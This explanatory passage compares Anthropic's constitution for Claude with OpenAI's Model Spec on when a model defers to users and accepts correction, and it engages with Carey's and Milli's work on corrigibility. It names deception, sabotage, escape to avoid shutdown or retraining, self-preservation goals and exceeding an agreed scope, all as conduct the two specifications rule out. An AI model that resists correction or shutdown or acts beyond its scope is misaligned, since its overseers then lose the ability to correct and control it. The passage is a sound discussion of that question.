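Developers of language models also have to specify in writing when a model should obey. Under Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, the model should work out what a person most plausibly wants and interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should respect her decision on matters that are hers to decide.

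Claude may also refuse a task it considers seriously unethical, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But it should not use deception, sabotage or escape to avoid correction, retraining or shutdown. Under the constitution, this priority should not depend on Claude's uncertainty about its own judgement, because people don't have the same evidence as the model and should be able to trust it anyway. On this point, Anthropic sides with Carey against a design in which the robot defers less as it becomes more confident. Anthropic also accepts that Claude should not resist even in cases where resisting would have been right.

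The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. The model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking for clarification. If a user seems to be making a mistake, the model should say so but leave the final decision to the user. It must not adopt goals of its own, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. When it works autonomously, it must stay within an agreed scope, which includes a time to stop unless someone approves an extension.

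Neither document sets a level of confidence at which the model may override a user for her own good, so a model that follows either one gives up much of the autonomy advantage that Milli and colleagues describe. Both documents describe how a model should behave, and developers then try to train the model to behave that way, so neither is a verified module of the kind Carey wants. Training that fails to teach a model the intended behavior might also fail to teach it to accept correction as intended.
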